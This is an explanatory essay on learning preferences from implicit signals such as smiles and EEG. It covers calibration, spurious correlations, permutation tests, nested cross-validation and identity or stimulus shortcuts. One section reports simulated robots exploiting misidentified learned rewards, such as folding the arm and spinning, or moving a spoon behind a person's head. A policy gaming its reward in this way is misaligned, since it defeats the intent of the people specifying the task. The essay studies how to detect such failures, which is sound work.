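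In *Evidence Before Sampling* (2026), Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues kept refusals separate from missing offers, using data on nine business products. The researchers recorded a negative outcome when a customer received an offer and didn't buy within 30 days, but no outcome when the customer never received an offer. They then looked for rules linking customer characteristics to unusually low purchase rates and used these rules to choose likely negatives among the missing offers. Each rule had to rest on enough observed outcomes, hold up under statistical uncertainty, add something to simpler rules and be specific to the product. Training on these negatives instead of randomly chosen ones produced a 12.5% improvement in a measure of how well the model found buyers.

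Even a recorded refusal does not necessarily mean dislike. An example rule from Rajpal and colleagues combines a low bank balance with low direct deposits, which may reflect what customers can afford. Similarly, a straight face on camera does not necessarily mean that the listener dislikes the song, but the kitchen team can at least leave plays unlabelled when the camera could not see her face. If a song's score correlates more strongly with how often the camera could see her than with how often she smiled when it could, the model has probably learned how visible she was rather than what she likes.

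### Reading scores from oversampled data as probabilities

Some reactions are so rare that a model can be right almost every time by predicting that they never happen. To prevent this, developers often train the model on data with a higher share of positive examples than occurs in real use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to predict heart emoji, which Meta's users gave to about 0.1% of chatbot messages. In the training data, 10% of messages had one. Oversampling helps the model learn what distinguishes the rare cases, but it also inflates the predicted probability of a reaction.

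Bayes' theorem shows by how much. Let π be the share of positives in real use and τ their share in training. For a given message,

true odds = likelihood ratio × π / (1 − π)

training odds = likelihood ratio × τ / (1 − τ)

Oversampling doesn't change the likelihood ratio, as long as developers choose examples at random from the messages with a heart and from those without one. Dividing the first equation by the second therefore cancels the ratio:

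true odds = training odds × [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − τ) / τ]

With π = 0.001 and τ = 0.1, the multiplier is about 0.009. A score of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1 in the training data, so the true odds are about 0.009 and the probability is about 0.9%. The table applies the correction to other scores, assuming the model fits its training data well.

| Model's score | Probability of a heart in real use |
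|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

The correction subtracts about 4.7 from every item's raw score r. The order of the items stays the same, so an app that only plays the highest-scoring song is unaffected. But an app that records a preference whenever the score passes 0.5 may do so when the predicted reaction has less than a 1% chance of happening.

A team can detect the problem by comparing the average score on ordinary traffic with the real reaction rate. Han and colleagues report an average score of 0.022 for their baseline chatbot on a fixed set of prompts. That is about 22 times the rate at which users gave hearts, though the choice of prompts may explain some of the gap. Even the corrected score is only the probability that a user gives a heart, which is different from the probability that the user liked the answer.

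### Learning a feature that accompanies the preferred option

Having friends over can also mislead the app about how much a listener likes a whole type of music. If dance songs usually play at those times, training will give weight to the dance beat because it helps predict her smiles. Researchers call this kind of mistake causal confusion.

Tien, He and colleagues studied the problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using simulated tasks whose true reward they knew. In three of the tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person or scratch an itch. They produced attempts of varying quality by replacing between 0% and 100% of a well-trained robot's actions with random ones. They then paired the attempts and used the true reward to label the better one in each pair. They used the Bradley–Terry model to train a neural network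 on 52,326 of these comparisons, and tested it on 1,770 comparisons between other attempts. Finally, they trained one robot to maximise the network's scores and another to maximise the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

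The reward models scored the bad robots higher than the good ones, so a failure to maximise the learned scores can't explain these results. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Faster joint movement went with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the robot followed this weak association to speeds far beyond those in the data. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. Most recorded attempts had approached from the front, where moving further in the same direction also brings the spoon closer to the mouth. The test comparisons came from the same mixture of attempts, so they didn't reveal the difference between moving further and getting closer.

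When Tien and colleagues varied the conditions, removing irrelevant measurements generally helped, except in the feeding task, which required the misleading measurement. Noisy labels made the robots perform worse even when test accuracy stayed high. In one set of runs, adding more noisy comparisons seemed to reduce performance, although fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. Labels based on faint smiles would be wrong much more often.

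Missing information hurt performance the most. When the researchers hid the food from the feeding reward model, the robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot with the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the information was essential for learning the reward but not for doing the task. The kitchen app has a similar problem, because the cause of a smile is often outside the camera's view.

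These are simulations in which a robot could search for extreme behaviour. An app that only ranks existing songs has fewer ways to exploit a wrong score, but one that composes music to maximise predicted smiles would be much more like the simulated robots.

Later experiments separated the preferred feature from one that accompanied it. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained reward models to prefer a robot that handled the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. A standard model was 98% accurate on new examples of the same kind and 54% accurate after the researchers swapped the colours. When the model learned from camera images, the swap reduced its accuracy from 83% to 17%. That is far worse than guessing, so the model must have been choosing mostly by colour.

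Swapping one feature in this way is also a good test for other products. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) requires that a reward stay the same when only an irrelevant attribute changes, such as an answer's length or style.

Hwang and colleagues also gave the model a reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger", and trained it to explain the choice using features related to that reason. This raised accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task to 82%. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, accuracy was still 78%. The researchers generated both the preferences and the reasons automatically, and the reasons people give may be less reliable, especially for something like a smile.

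In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tried choosing more informative comparisons instead. In some of their tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal and stops, so a reward model may learn to reward still water. Their method selects the attempts whose ranking would most reduce the model's uncertainty. It had the highest average return on five of six tasks, but with only five runs per task, the researchers say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong.

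### Letting expressive users set the pattern for everyone

Most listeners react too rarely for the team to train a separate model for each of them, so the team will probably fit one model to everybody. If that model learns that upbeat songs get more smiles, it will recommend upbeat songs even to people who have never smiled at one.

The people who react most have the most influence on what the model learns. Suppose the model counts each smile as a positive label, and 100 expressive users smile 60 times each while 900 reserved users smile twice each. The expressive users are 10% of the group but supply 6,000 of the 7,800 positive labels, or 77%.

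Suppose everybody hears equal numbers of upbeat and slow songs. Upbeat songs draw 70% of the expressive users' smiles but only 30% of the reserved users' smiles. In the combined data, 61% of smiles are for upbeat songs, so the model learns that people smile more at upbeat songs, even though the reserved users, who are nine in ten, smile more at slow ones. The model's average accuracy can look respectable because the expressive users also supply most of the positive test cases. The team has to calculate accuracy separately for each person to see the problem.

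Giving each user a separate baseline, to account for how often they smile, helps less than one might expect. The information a person's plays provide about a shared pattern is roughly n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of plays and p is how often the person smiles. With 200 plays each, this is 42 for an expressive user and about 2 for a reserved one. The expressive group would still supply about 70% of the information about how upbeat songs affect smiling.

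Counting every user equally would lower the estimate for upbeat songs from 61% to 34%, but the expressive users would then get the wrong pattern, because one pattern can't describe both groups. Partial pooling, which combines each person's data with the group's, can allow for the difference.

Expressive users may also play different music from other users. If they play mostly dance music, a model without personal baselines may attribute their smiles to the music, even though they would have smiled at almost anything. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar problem with chatbots. If one type of prompt usually comes with one objective in training, a reward model may treat the type of prompt as a cause of the reward.

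### Why more data of the same kind cures only random error

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes confusion about rewards to limited preference data. Collecting more may solve this, depending on what the new data contain. Data from more evenings would help the kitchen app separate cheerful moods from liked songs. But if the app had ten times as many users of each type, the expressive ones would still supply 77% of the smiles, and a phone in a pocket would still miss most of the listener's reactions to the walking song.

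Moya, Semendinger and colleagues analyse the problem mathematically in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (2026). They study direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They divide a model's error in real use into two parts:

error = shift term + estimation term

The estimation term is random error from a limited sample, which averages out as data accumulate. The shift term comes from what the model would learn from unlimited data of the same kind. In a simplified version of the method, the learned weights settle at

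weights = (2/β) × Σ⁻¹ × μ

Here μ is the average difference in features between preferred and rejected options, Σ describes how those differences vary together, and β is a training setting. None of the three depends on the number of comparisons, so more data only brings the learned weights closer to the same values. An irrelevant feature can get a nonzero weight because preferred options tend to have more of it, or because it varies together with a feature that matters.

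The weight does no harm while the association lasts. If friends always came over when dance songs played, the app would keep predicting smiles correctly. To test what happens when an association changes, Moya and colleagues trained a language model to choose hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size were only correlated with quality. The model was 92% accurate on data similar to its training data, 74% accurate when the researchers suppressed the correlation and 64% accurate when they reversed it.

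More data can help a model learn to ignore an irrelevant feature if the model observes everything that matters and the data include enough exceptions to the association. This may be why results on larger data sets are mixed. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326, success rose from 6% to 60% in the feeding task but only from 4% to 10% in the reaching task. In a simulated running task, larger data sets mostly corrected the learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward depending almost entirely on forward speed, which the model could observe directly. In Hwang and colleagues' picking task, ten times as many comparisons raised a standard model's colour-swapped accuracy from 57% to 69%. The version with reasons went from 73% to 91%, so it was more accurate with 200 comparisons than the standard model was with 2,000.

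Data that break the association are more useful. Moya and colleagues added ties, which are pairs of equally good options that differ in irrelevant features. They chose the "winner" of each pair at random. Since the irrelevant features can't predict a random winner, training reduces their weight. With the hotels, adding ties raised accuracy from 64% to 87% when the association was reversed and left accuracy on ordinary data at 92%.

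Some ties are more useful for training than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) picked the ties that a model wrongly scored as most unequal. In one test, the safer of two answers was always preferred and usually contained more emoji. When the researchers reversed the emoji pattern, a model trained with 500 selected ties was 68% accurate, compared with 59% for one trained with 500 random ties. Emoji still often misled the better model, even though the researchers had added the emoji themselves and knew exactly what to remove.

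With real preferences, it is harder to know which options are equally good. A commenter on the forum post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* objected that developers can only judge ties by an imperfect measure of quality. The researchers agreed that ties can't correct errors in that measure, but said they can still reduce reliance on cruder measures. For the kitchen team, declaring two different songs a tie would require knowing that the listener likes them equally, which is what the app is trying to find out. The same song played with and without friends in the room is a safer tie, because the song is identical both times.

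## Checking that a pattern is more than chance

Even a team that removes every misleading association can mistake luck for a pattern. The risk grows with each model version it tries, because one may score well by chance. A study of people playing Space Invaders shows how hard it can be to tell a small real gain from a lucky one.

### A small gain from watching players' faces

In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) recruited 360 people online to play the game twice with a computer-controlled partner. In one game, the partner crossed to the player's side of the screen to help while it still had enemies on its own side. In the other, it helped only after clearing them. The order varied between participants, who said at the end which partner they preferred, or that they had no preference. The researchers excluded people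 who withdrew, had a poor connection or had too little webcam footage, leaving 194. Of these, 116 preferred the late helper, 50 the early helper, and 28 had no preference.

OpenFace software measured each player's gaze, head position and 17 facial movements from the webcam images. Candon and colleagues reduced each game to 59 summary numbers, such as the average and maximum strength of each movement. After each game, players also answered survey questions, including whether they had liked the partner's behaviour. Four common types of classifier predicted the final preference, first from the survey answers alone and then with the facial and head measurements added. Each prediction came from a model trained on the other 193 people (leave-one-out cross-validation).

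The researchers scored the models by F1, averaged over the three possible answers so that the 28 people without a preference counted as much, as a group, as the 116 who preferred the late helper. Always predicting the late helper would score 0.25. Picking one of the three answers at random scored about 0.29, and guessing in proportion to the real answers scored about 0.33.

| Classifier | Best F1, survey only | Best F1, survey plus face and head | Change |
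|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | +0.06 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | +0.03 |
| Small neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 | +0.03 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

Every score is well above the guessing baselines, so the models almost certainly learned something about preferences. But most of that came from the survey answers, and the evidence that faces help rests on changes of 0.03 to 0.06 in the scores.

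Predicting a few more people's answers correctly can produce a change of that size. For one answer, F1 is twice the number of correct predictions of that answer, divided by the number of times the model predicted it plus the number of people who gave it. Suppose a model predicts "no preference" for 20 people and is right about 8 of them, while 28 people gave that answer. Its F1 for that answer is 16 / (20 + 28), or 0.33. If it were right about four more, the F1 would be 24 / 48, or 0.50, and the average F1 over the three answers would rise by nearly 0.06, which could match the largest gain in the table.

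Each figure in the table is the best of several attempts. The survey answers came in 4 versions and the facial measurements in 20, giving up to 80 combinations. The table may therefore compare the best of 4 scores for the survey alone with the best of 80 for the two together. If the scores varied only by chance, independently and with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 4 would typically be 0.02 above average and the best of 80 nearly 0.05 above it. The larger search alone would then produce a gain of almost 0.03.

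The real effect of searching could be smaller, because all the combinations use the same 194 people and their errors are related. Useless measurements also tend to make a classifier worse, so an improvement after adding measurements is some evidence that they are useful. The agreement between three of the four classifiers is weaker evidence than it might seem. If each classifier were equally likely to improve or get worse, independently of the others, at least three would improve 31% of the time, and shared data makes such agreement more likely.

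The result is therefore promising but weak. Some combination of survey answers and facial measurements predicted these people's preferences better than the best survey-only version, but it might not do so for other people.

### Comparing with a model that lacks the signal

The guessing baselines are too easy to beat to show how much facial data adds. A fair baseline includes everything except the emotional signal. The survey-only models come close to this, and their only disadvantage is that they had fewer attempts.

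Later results from the same study lack such a baseline. When Candon and colleagues added game records, such as final scores and remaining lives, the support vector machine reached 0.60, the highest score. They did not report a model with survey answers and game records but no facial data, which might have scored just as high.

For the kitchen app, the baseline should include whatever the team already knows, such as past ratings, the time of day and each song's general popularity. If smiles don't improve on that baseline, they have no practical use in recommendations, even if they predict liking better than chance.

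### Shuffling the data and repeating the whole search

A permutation test estimates how large a gain luck would produce. To test whether faces helped in the Space Invaders study, a researcher would:

1. Give each participant's facial measurements to another participant at random, leaving everyone's survey answers and stated preference in place.
2. Run the entire search again, with all the combinations and classifiers, and record how far the best score with faces exceeds the best score without them.
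3. Repeat this with, say, 1,000 different shuffles.
4. Count how many shuffles produced a gain at least as large as the real one.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there is nothing to find, and the usual estimate is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real result) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 120 of the 1,000 shuffles gave a gain of 0.06 or more, p would be 121 / 1,001, or about 0.12, and the gain would be unremarkable. If only 9 did, p would be about 0.01. The test is approximate because shuffling also breaks any link between people's faces and their survey answers. Candon and colleagues reported no permutation test, but they published their anonymised data, so others could run one.

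The more familiar version shuffles the labels (here, the stated preferences) to test whether the whole model predicts better than chance. In this study, it would probably give a very small p-value because of the survey answers, even if the faces contributed nothing.

A test that shuffles the labels must repeat the whole search on each shuffled set. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured the effect of reporting only the best of many attempts. They shuffled the diagnoses in two sets of gene data from cancer studies, then tried 124 versions of standard classifiers on each shuffled set. Although the labels were random, the lowest error rate among the 124 had a median of 31% for colon cancer and 41% for prostate cancer. A researcher who shuffled the labels only for the winning version would be comparing the best of 124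 results with chance results from a single version, and would often find the winner "significant".

Researchers sometimes repeat only part of the procedure when they shuffle the labels. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer’s Disease, Frontotemporal Dementia* (2026) describes a test that repeated feature selection and tuning for each of 1,000 shuffles, but only for three selected models. If their scores influenced which models were selected, the test doesn't account for that. In *Detecting sleep deprivation from running biomechanics using machine learning classification* (2026), the researchers repeated the feature selection but kept the settings they had tuned on the real labels, to save computing time.

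Each runner in the sleep study contributed many observations, so the researchers tossed one coin per runner and swapped either all of that runner's labels or none. Shuffling whole groups like this gives the correct comparison because shuffling single observations would have destroyed the similarity between recordings of the same person, which a model can exploit even when the labels mean nothing. *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses* (2018) shows that when recordings are grouped this way, the accuracy expected by chance can exceed 50%.

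Even a perfect permutation test rules out only chance. A model can pass it by identifying which film clip a person is watching, as *Stimulus identity rather than emotion drives EEG classification on the FACED dataset* (2026) reports for a widely used collection of brain recordings.

### Keeping the choice of model away from the test

Candon and colleagues never trained a model on data from the person whose preference it was predicting. But they identified the best combination after seeing the predictions for all 194 people, so the score they reported came from a model selected using every participant's data.

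Nested cross-validation removes this overlap with two loops. The outer loop sets some people aside. The inner loop compares all the combinations and settings using only the remaining people, and picks the best one. That choice is used to predict the preferences of the people set aside, and the process repeats until everyone has been set aside once. Different rounds may pick different combinations and settings, so the final score measures how well the whole procedure of searching and choosing works on people left out of the search.

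Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated data sets of pure noise, each with 40 samples and 6,000 random features, and tuned a support vector machine on each to get the lowest error in leave-one-out cross-validation. In 38% of the data sets, the tuned model's cross-validation error was below 30%, but on new data it did no better than guessing. Nested cross-validation gave estimates very close to the error on new data.

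A larger sample reduces the bias but may not remove it. In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (2019), Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues still found bias at 1,000 samples with ordinary cross-validation. Nested cross-validation was unbiased at every sample size they tried. They also found that choosing features on the full data caused considerably more bias than tuning settings on it. In the chatbot study, Chang and colleagues chose their mouse and gaze features on the full data.

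The Space Invaders study was more careful about tuning. Candon and colleagues chose each classifier's settings using the survey answers and kept those settings when they added facial data, which if anything favoured the survey-only models. For some versions, they also used a random forest to pick six survey features, but they do not describe repeating that selection each time they left a person out. This could have inflated the results in both columns of the table.

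The main drawback of doing all this properly is the computing time. With ten groups in each loop, comparing 80 combinations takes about 8,000 training runs, and a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles raises that to 8 million. This is feasible for small classifiers but not for large neural networks. *Network, Anatomical, and Non-Imaging Measures for the Prediction of ADHD Diagnosis* (2012) calls permutation testing perhaps the most elegant way to test a whole table of results, but uses fewer shuffles because of the computation required.

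### Choosing the best moment in training

Developers usually save a copy of a neural network, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training data. If they test 80 checkpoints and report the best score, that score is partly due to chance, because it depends on which checkpoint happened to suit the test data.

Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, measured how much of the resulting improvement is real. They used the SEED collections of brain recordings from people watching emotional films. For each trained network, they divided the test films into two groups, chose the best checkpoint on one group and scored it on both, then swapped the groups. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they chose from 80 checkpoints instead of 5, for a network designed to use the relationships between electrodes.

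| Recordings | Change on the films used for choosing | Change on the other films (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SEED, training and testing in the same session | +6.24 | −1.24 (−2.67 to 0.26) |
| SEED, separate sessions | +8.06 | +4.47 (1.79 to 7.25) |
| SEED-IV, separate sessions | +7.95 | +4.27 (2.00 to 6.53) |
| SEED-V, separate sessions | +9.08 | +2.75 (0.79 to 4.78) |

In the same-session test, the apparent improvement did not carry over to other films. With separate sessions, between about a third and just over half of it did. Some checkpoints really were better than others for the new session, so the improvement was not all luck. The two designs also differed in other ways, including the amount of training data, so the change of session may not explain the different results.

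Even the real part of the gain required labels from the session being tested. When Suo and colleagues chose checkpoints using a different session, having more checkpoints to choose from brought no clear improvement. When a new listener starts using an app, its developers have no ratings from her to choose a checkpoint with. They should therefore choose one using a separate group of listeners, or fix the length of training in advance, before looking at the test results.

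### Counting people instead of frames

A webcam that takes 15 images a second, as in the Space Invaders study, collects 2,700 in a three-minute game, but each participant has only one final preference. Treating every image as separate evidence would repeat the mistake of counting five smiles from one phone call as five independent observations.

The usual correction depends on how similar one person's observations are to each other. If each person contributes m observations with a correlation of ρ between them, the sample is worth the total number of observations divided by

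1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose 50 listeners each play 200 songs, and the correlation ρ between plays by the same listener is only 0.1. The divisor is 1 + (200 − 1)ρ = 20.9, so the 10,000 plays carry about as much information as 480 independent ones. A confidence interval calculated as if all 10,000 were independent will be less than a quarter of its proper width.

Resampling people avoids the need to estimate ρ. For the Space Invaders study, a researcher would draw 194 participants at random from the original 194, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference in F1 between the models with and without faces. Each draw keeps all of a person's observations together and tests both models on the same people. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval for the gain. Suo and colleagues resampled their 15 or 16 participants this way 20,000 times for each interval.

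Candon and colleagues avoided the worst of the problem by summarising each game and making one prediction per person, but they reported no interval. An invented example, with accuracy in place of F1, shows how wide it might be. If adding faces corrected the predictions for 25 of 194 people and made them wrong for 14 others, accuracy would rise by 5.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 12. Because the interval includes zero, a gain that looks useful could still be due to chance.

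An interval like this also leaves out the variation that would come from training the models again, and it doesn't correct for choosing the best of 80.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05, which a test of pure noise will manage 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the probability that none does so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, so

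P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Running 20 tests in one study is common. The sleep-deprivation study tested 20 combinations of model, motion-capture system and task. A team that checks whether each of 17 facial movements predicts liking has already run 17 tests before it considers gaze or head position.

*Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (Razmara, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists several corrections for running many tests. The simplest, Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each needs a p-value below 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. In a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles, a result would then pass only if at most one shuffle matched it. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as they do when they all use the same people. Another method controls the false discovery rate,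 the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It suits a team screening many facial features for further study that can tolerate a few mistakes.

A third correction compares the best real result with the best result from each shuffle, whichever test produced it. Every shuffle preserves the overlap between tests, so the correction is no stricter than it needs to be. A permutation test that repeats the whole search already works this way, so it needs no further correction for the versions it includes, but it can't correct for versions that the team tried and forgot to include.

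### Repeating the result with new people

Replication with new participants is the most convincing check, because their data did not influence the earlier analysis choices. It works only if the team commits to those choices first. For the Space Invaders study, that would mean choosing one classifier, one version of the facial measurements and one score, then recruiting new players.

Nobody appears to have done this yet. The chapter on facial expressions in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026) reports the results from the same 194 people. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which participants assembled pizzas with a robot, but it used their actions, not their faces, as implicit feedback.

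The replication would need to be larger than the original. Suppose adding faces changes whether the prediction is right for 20% of people. The study would then need about 440 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6 percentage points in accuracy at the usual significance threshold. If luck inflated the first estimate and the true gain is 3 points, it would need about 1,700. Webcam studies also lose participants, and Candon and colleagues had to exclude 46% of theirs.

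Inflated first estimates are probably common. Vabalas and colleagues reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people and found that smaller studies reported higher accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70. Their simulations confirm that faulty validation can produce this pattern. A tendency to publish small studies only when they succeed can also produce it, and larger samples may include more varied people who are harder to classify.

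### How unreliable labels limit a model's score

Unreliable labels can give even a good model a disappointing score, much as measurement error weakens a correlation.

Suppose the kitchen team asks listeners whether they like each song, and a fraction e of the answers are wrong at random, through carelessness or a slip of the thumb. A model that is right about people's real tastes with probability a will agree with their answers with probability

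a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 80%, and a model that scores 70% is actually right about 83% of the time. A real improvement of 6 percentage points shows up as only 3.6.

The team can estimate e by asking the same question twice. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the answers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 68% when e is 20%. The estimate is too low if listeners remember their first answer and repeat it, and too high if their tastes change in between.

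Candon and colleagues asked each player for a final preference only once, so the highest score a model could have reached is unknown. It may have been fairly low, since even models given survey answers about whether each player had liked each partner's behaviour scored only about 0.50. Perhaps many players were nearly indifferent and would have answered differently on another day, though the classifiers may also have made poor use of the survey answers.

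Label noise doesn't always explain a weak result. The calculation assumes that errors are random, but a consistent habit such as polite answering can raise a score instead of lowering it. Improving the labels is safer than correcting the score afterwards, because the correction also magnifies any part of the score that is due to chance.

### When a small study finds nothing

Suppose the team tests whether a model can use smiles to predict which of two songs a listener prefers, and it is right for 26 of 50 listeners. Its accuracy is 52%, with a 95% interval from about 38% to 66%. The smiles could be useless, or better evidence than the mouse and gaze data in the chatbot study. If the true accuracy were 55%, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in ten. The team would need nearly 800 listeners for an 80% chance of detecting it.

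Discussing their own results, Suo and colleagues warn that an interval that includes zero does not establish that two methods perform equally well. On SEED-V, a simpler network's accuracy on the other films changed by 0.23 points when the choice of checkpoints widened, with an interval from −1.77 to 2.16. On SEED-IV, it changed by 2.20 points, with an interval from −0.18 to 4.89. Both intervals include zero, but only the narrower SEED-V interval makes a gain of 4 points unlikely.

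The kitchen team should therefore decide before the study how much improvement would justify pointing a camera at people while they cook. If the whole interval falls below that figure, the team has good reason to leave the camera off. If the interval includes both zero and that figure, the team needs more listeners before it can decide.

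## Checking that the model has not learned the person or the stimulus

Even if the kitchen team's model passes a permutation test, it may have learned to recognise the listener or the song. Recognising either one can raise accuracy a lot, even if the model detects no reaction to the music.

### Recognising the person

Suppose half of the app's users like 80% of the songs they hear and the other half like 20%. A model that recognises faces only has to learn which half each user belongs to. If it always predicts "like" for the first half and "dislike" for the second, it will be right 80% of the time, even if the users' expressions never change.

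A random split doesn't catch this, because it puts plays from nearly every user in both the training and test sets. Subject hold-out tests only on people absent from training, so the model can't recognize them and its accuracy falls to 50%. Accuracy could stay higher if picky users share some visible trait, such as age. A quicker check is to train a baseline on only each user's account number. Under a random split it also scores 80%, so the camera has not improved accuracy.

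Brain recordings identify people especially well. In *What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network on EEG from 50 people, some of whom had Parkinson's disease, and it could identify the person with an F1 of 98.6 out of 100. To test whether a network could "diagnose" the disease only by recognizing the person, they shuffled the diagnoses between people. Each person still had a single label, but it no longer reflected whether they had the disease.

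| Labels | F1, random split | F1, subject hold-out |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagnoses | 98.4 | 67.7 |
| Diagnoses shuffled between people | 98.2 | 49.6 |

Under the random split, meaningless diagnoses were almost as easy to predict as real ones. The model still scored 67.7 on real diagnoses when tested on new people, so the recordings contained some information about the disease, but far less than the random split suggested.

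The same recordings also had a moment-to-moment label for whether the person had just received a standard or an unusual stimulus. Knowing who someone is doesn't help predict this label, and F1 barely changed between the two splits (65.3 and 64.4).

In their survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) put emotion recognition in this second group. They write that the identity shortcut "is not available" there, because a person moves between emotions. That is true if everyone has the same mix of labels, but people often don't. In *Feature Selection for Continuous within- and Cross-User EEG-Based Emotion Recognition*, Bendrich, Kumar and Scheme (2022) used AMIGOS, a collection of recordings from people watching films. For eight of the participants, outside annotators rated arousal as high in less than 10% of the samples. A model that recognises one of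 those eight can always predict low arousal for that person and be right more than 90% of the time. Preferences can be just as lopsided, as with the picky and enthusiastic listeners.

### How the split changed accuracy on DEAP

DEAP is a popular collection of EEG recordings from 32 people. Each watched 40 one-minute music video excerpts and rated, among other things, how pleasant they felt on a scale from 1 to 9. Moreno-Alcayde, Traver and Leiva (2023), in *Sneaky emotions*, trained a network to predict whether that rating was above 5. They cut the recordings into pieces of one, two or four seconds and labelled each piece with the rating for the whole minute.

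The same network's accuracy ranged from about 50% to nearly 90%, depending on how the researchers divided the data. When the training data included nothing from the test people, accuracy was at chance. The researchers then moved 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of those people's other pieces into training, while keeping the test pieces fixed, and accuracy rose steadily. It rose most with the shortest pieces, although a one-second piece carries less information about a feeling than a four-second one. Shorter pieces are more numerous, so a test piece is more likely to have a near-copy in training. Letting the four-second pieces overlap also raised accuracy to about the level of the shorter pieces.

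Switching between five and ten folds changes how much data from other people goes into training, but accuracy stayed at chance in both cases, so a larger training set doesn't explain the rise.

Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues suggest that a short calibration session with each new user might help. It might, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. The added pieces could come from the same minute of video as the test pieces, and every piece of that minute has the same rating, so the network could do well by matching a test piece to a recording whose rating was already in its training data. A fair test of calibration would train on a new user's reactions to some videos and test on her reactions to others. When Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues held out videos but kept the same people, accuracy was only slightly higher than when they held out people.

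The chance-level result may partly reflect the choice of network. The paper cites earlier studies of DEAP that reported accuracies between about 69% and 80% on people not seen in training. The split mattered in those studies too. Keelawat and colleagues got 86.87% from a six-layer network with ordinary tenfold cross-validation, and 68.75% from a four-layer network when they left out one person at a time.

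### Recognising the video

Holding out subjects doesn't help if the model has learned to recognise what people are watching. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (Xu and Plataniotis, 2026) examines this problem in two datasets, FACED and SEED. In FACED, 123 people watched 28 clips, and the designers assigned one of nine emotional states to each clip. In SEED, 15 people watched 15 clips labelled positive, neutral or negative.

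Each clip in these collections has a fixed emotion label. A clip chosen to make people happy is labeled "happy" even for a viewer who was bored by it. A model can therefore predict the label by identifying the clip, without detecting the viewer's emotion. Clips differ in brightness, sound and pace, all of which can affect brain activity in similar ways across viewers. Testing on new people doesn't rule this out, because they watch the same clips. Researchers have reported accuracies as high as 97.7% on SEED.

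Xu and Plataniotis examined three published systems, CLISA, MSHCL and DAEST. Each has an encoder, a network that turns a recording into a list of numbers, and a classifier that predicts the emotion from those numbers. All three train the encoder to give similar outputs for different people watching the same clip. This teaches it to ignore differences between people, but could also teach it to recognise clips. Xu and Plataniotis did not test whether this kind of training causes encoders to recognise clips.

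To test whether each encoder's output identifies the clip, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to name the clip from that output. They then tested the probe on new people. FACED-2, a version of the FACED task with only positive and negative labels, leaves out the four neutral clips. With the remaining 24 clips, random guessing would name the right one 4.2% of the time. The probe on DAEST's encoder was right 58.5% of the time. Across all the systems and datasets, the probes scored between six and fifteen times chance.

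An encoder that represented only the emotion would also beat chance at identifying the clip, so beating chance doesn't show that an encoder has learned the stimulus. Knowing that a clip is positive narrows the choice from 24 clips to 12, which would allow a score of 8.3%. DAEST's encoder scored seven times that. With all nine emotions, most emotions have just three clips, so an encoder that represented only the emotion could score 33.3%. MSHCL's probe scored 25.5% there, so the probe alone is no evidence that this encoder represented anything beyond the emotion.

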